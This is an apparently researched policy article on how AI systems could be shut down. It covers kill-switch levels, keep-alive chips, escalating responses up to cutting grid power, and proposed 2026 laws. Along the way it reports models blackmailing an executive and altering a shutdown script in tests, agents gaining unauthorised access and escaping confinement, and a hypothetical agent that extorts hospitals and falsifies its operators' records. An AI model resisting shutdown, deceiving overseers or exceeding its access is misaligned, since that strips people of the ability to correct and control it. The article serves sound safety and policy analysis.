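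Researchers therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed amount to the measured rate. They may not know when to make a correction, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### From a test result to a real shutdown

A single run in which a model blackmails someone shows that the behaviour is possible. To estimate how often it would happen in use, a developer would also need to know how often an agent has a motive, a damaging secret and no better option. If one working session in a million were like this, a model with a 96% blackmail rate would make about one attempt per million sessions. Nobody has measured how common such situations are, and they will become more common if companies give agents more access to private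 information. The 96% rate is also specific to one scenario, and the maths tests show how much a change of wording can alter such a rate.

The blackmail test ends before the shutdown. Johnson, the executive Alex blackmails, was fictional, so the test could not show whether a real executive would give in or immediately cut off Alex's email access and wipe the model.

Palisade's test went further, because a model counted as resisting only if it kept working after it should have stopped. But the shutdown mechanism was a computer script that the model could alter. The high rates of resistance are a good reason not to put an off switch where an AI can reach it, but they don't show whether a model could defeat a switch outside its control.

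## What it takes to carry out a shutdown

The easiest AI system to stop is a confined one on known machines that belong to a single owner. According to Hall, cutting the servers' power or network connection may then be enough. An operator with access to the hardware can do this without relying on a script that the AI could alter. The owner needs nobody's permission to unplug the machines and can rehearse the shutdown with a harmless program.

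To shut down the AI, the operator has to cut the power that reaches its machine. Disconnecting the network leaves the AI running, and cutting the grid supply may do so too, because data centres have batteries and generators that take over. The shutdown switch should therefore sit between this backup supply and the machine.

A second switch helps if it works separately from the first. Two switches that each fail 1% of the time will both fail only 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent. If both rely on a control computer that fails 0.5% of the time, the pair will fail at least fifty times as often. A hand-operated circuit breaker makes a good second switch because it needs no computer.

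### Many machines and many owners

A commercial AI is harder to stop because it runs on many computers at once. A company can turn off individual servers, but Axios points out that there is "no single plug to pull". Suppose a model runs at 100 sites and an attempt to stop it at any one of them works 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping it at all 100 is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). To have a 99% chance overall, the company needs each attempt to work 99.99% of the time. Missing one site may not matter if the fault lies in a single customer's session, but if the AI is trying to keep running, one surviving copy may be enough.

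Officials may not know where the AI is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that the sites that could run a system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

The developer may also have no control over a model it has licensed to someone else. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. The developer can't stop it, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. The firm could stop it, but the firm's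 staff see nothing wrong because the agent has falsified their records.

The same difficulty arises even where no licence is involved if a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief takes them, because the developer can then shut down only the copies that it runs itself.

### Where people can intervene

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that people can build a kill switch at many levels, from the hardware to the communications through which an AI acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a stop and may have no connection with the developer. A stop at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

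The table applies this approach to six levels.

| Level | Who can usually act | A narrow stop | A broad stop, and what else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect thousands, with all the other work they do |
| Server | Owner or cloud provider | Shut down one machine | Shut down a whole cluster, including unrelated programs on it |
| Data centre | Site operator, or the utility that supplies it | Power off one room | Power off the building, including other customers' systems |
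| Network | Site operator and internet providers | Block one address | Cut all of a site's connections; the AI can go on computing |
| Account | Developer or cloud provider | Suspend one user or agent | Suspend every user, including those who did nothing wrong |
| Model | Developer | Disable one ability | Stop every copy the developer runs, and the products built on it |

The right level for a stop depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can suspend the criminal's access or a network provider can block the address. An agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, and the people who control them will have to coordinate. Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone ordering a stop may need to know: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that mechanism and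 how to reach them, and how to check that the stop worked.

An operator needs precise information to carry out a targeted shutdown. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's entire account. According to Axios, it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. That should stop an agent if the company has all its credentials on record, but the operator can't revoke any that nobody knows about.

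Poor information can also turn a narrow order into a broad shutdown. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order effectively shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

Trying a narrow stop first is reasonable if a failed attempt does little harm. Suppose a narrow stop costs almost nothing but works only 60% of the time, while a broad one always works and costs $50 million in lost business. If the narrow stop fails, the incident does *h* million dollars of further harm before the operator notices and uses the broad one. Starting with the narrow stop then costs 0.4 × (50 + *h*) million dollars on average, which is less than 50 million as long as *h* is below 75. The further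 harm from an ordinary software fault will often be below $75 million. The harm from an AI that could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere probably won't be, so in that case the operator should start with the broad stop.

### Chips that need permission to run

Nitzberg proposes chips that stop unless they receive a keep-alive signal every minute. The threat to publish patients' records unless a daily code arrives works the same way.

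In a typical design, an authority signs each message with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting the message. Each message also carries a time or serial number, so nobody can reuse an old one. A valid message resets a timer on the chip. If the timer runs out before the next valid message arrives, the chip stops computing. The authority can therefore stop the chip by no longer sending messages, without having to find it or get a command through to it. Cutting the chip's connection also stops it once the timer runs out.

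Needless stops are more likely if chips need frequent messages of permission from an authority to keep running. A chip that needs a message every minute needs 525,600 a year. If each message has a one-in-a-million chance of being lost, and a single lost message stops the chip, the chip has a 41% chance of at least one needless stop a year. In a data centre with 10,000 such chips, about 14 would stop every day. Letting chips run for an hour without a message would prevent nearly all of these stops, but a dangerous system could then run for up to an hour after the authority withdrew its permission.

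In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank believes manufacturers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every cutting-edge chip had the licensing mechanism. Even then, an AI could run on older chips without it.

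A laboratory can shut down a single confined system without an international agreement. It can fit a keep-alive timer to the machine's power supply, so that the power cuts off unless an overseer keeps renewing the signal by hand.

### Why grid power is the last resort

Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses to an out-of-control AI as a ladder of six steps.

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
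|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
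| 5 | Force network providers to disconnect it | Internet providers and exchanges, site operator | Many companies have to act, and missing one path is a problem |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. Colgan and colleagues think people would most want it in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and its developer can't or won't stop it. Even then, they consider it "at best a weak backstop". In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

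Data centres are built to survive power cuts. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The US government relies on this ability. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) describes a July request for East Coast data centres to switch to backup generators, which would free grid power for residents' air conditioning.

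US officials also have no fast legal way to cut the power. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for an urgent disconnection of this kind, or for a computing facility whose autonomous activity could affect people thousands of miles away. If no company acts voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. A judge might eventually order a disconnection, but by then the AI might have copied itself elsewhere.

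Cutting the power can therefore stop an AI only if

time to detect it + time to locate it + time to get an order + time until backup power runs out < time the AI needs to move

If detecting and locating an AI takes one day, the shutdown order takes three, and the generators then run for two more, an AI that can move within those six days will escape. An order that also covered the generators would save two days. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and a shutdown is unlikely to work against those.

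A capable AI could try to make the earlier steps fail together by deceiving or coercing the people responsible for them, as it could with the four conditions for a reliable shutdown.

### When the system is confined

Nearly all of these obstacles concern systems that are deployed or have escaped. A laboratory doesn't have to search for an AI on its own machines or ask a court for permission to turn it off. A confined system has no licensees running it, no customers depending on it, and no copies running elsewhere. The difficulty of stopping a worldwide service therefore applies to a confined system only if confinement has failed.

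A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let *c* be the chance that confinement has held, *a* the chance that the stop works if it has, and *b* the chance that the stop works if it hasn't. Then

P(stop works) = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

Suppose a shutdown works 99% of the time if the AI is still confined and 30% of the time if it has escaped. If there is a 95% chance that the AI is still confined, the shutdown works about 96% of the time, but if that chance is 70%, it works only 78% of the time. Improving the local switch from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point in either case. Better confinement or a better plan for an escape could add far more.

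Confinement has failed in other cases besides the Hugging Face breach. An article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside companies during tests. A laboratory also ends confinement when it releases a model. Pulling the plug was enough during testing, but it will not stop a model that customers are using at a hundred sites, so the laboratory needs a new shutdown plan before the release.

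### The laws proposed in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 led politicians to propose mandatory kill switches. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The requirement would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

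If the department determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order the company to take any of these steps. Serious incidents would include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They would also include a loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Extorting users could count as a loss of control even if the AI had not yet carried out its threat.

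The company would have to preserve the model's weights, which investigators could then study. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. The fine for ignoring the order could reach $20 million a day. That would be severe for a company near the $500 million threshold, but a company whose system earned $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, could lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the system down completely. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

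The bill mostly excludes confined systems because it counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, so it would not cover this model even if lawyers successfully argued that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment.

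The bill might not help with the licensed model in the Brown white paper either, because the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little for it to apply, and the developer could not stop the firm's copy. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the congressional term ended in early January. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two other bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced the other bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

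In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that directed the state to work towards an AI kill switch but did not create one. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November the governor released recommendations, not yet law, that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

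Some developers also want a legal requirement. In mid-September Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches, Hall reports.

The British government rejected a similar power that month. Members of the House of Lords had asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or others developed it abroad (BBC, via Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

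Daniel Kokotajlo, who described the commitment races, had some sympathy with the refusal. He thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure, according to Monitor's Slovenian article *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*. Parliament had yet to vote on the proposal in mid-September. The government's argument is strong for a foreign service that British people use over the internet, but it doesn't apply to a confined system in a British laboratory, because the laboratory can unplug it.

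### Who decides, and what else stops

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that lawmakers have not made clear who could use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made a related criticism of the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department relied on export-control law. In his view, the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it.

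If the standard for a shutdown is vague, officials might shut down a system because of a political dispute with its developer, or lawyers might argue over the meaning of "loss of control" while an incident gets worse. A precise standard reduces both dangers, but an AI could keep its behavior just short of what would trigger a shutdown, as it could with a narrow definition of a threat.

A broad shutdown may also stop services that people need. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, arguing that a mandatory switch would itself cause a catastrophe. A single command that could stop AI across a country would attract attackers, who could do more damage with it as hospitals and power companies came to depend on AI. Dividing control among several people would make misuse harder but would also slow a legitimate shutdown.

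McEachran advises organisations to plan for losing an AI service they use every day. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. With a good fallback, a hospital could keep working, and officials would have less reason to delay the shutdown. But an earlier version of the same model may share the fault that made it necessary, so a hospital would be safer with a backup that doesn't use the model.
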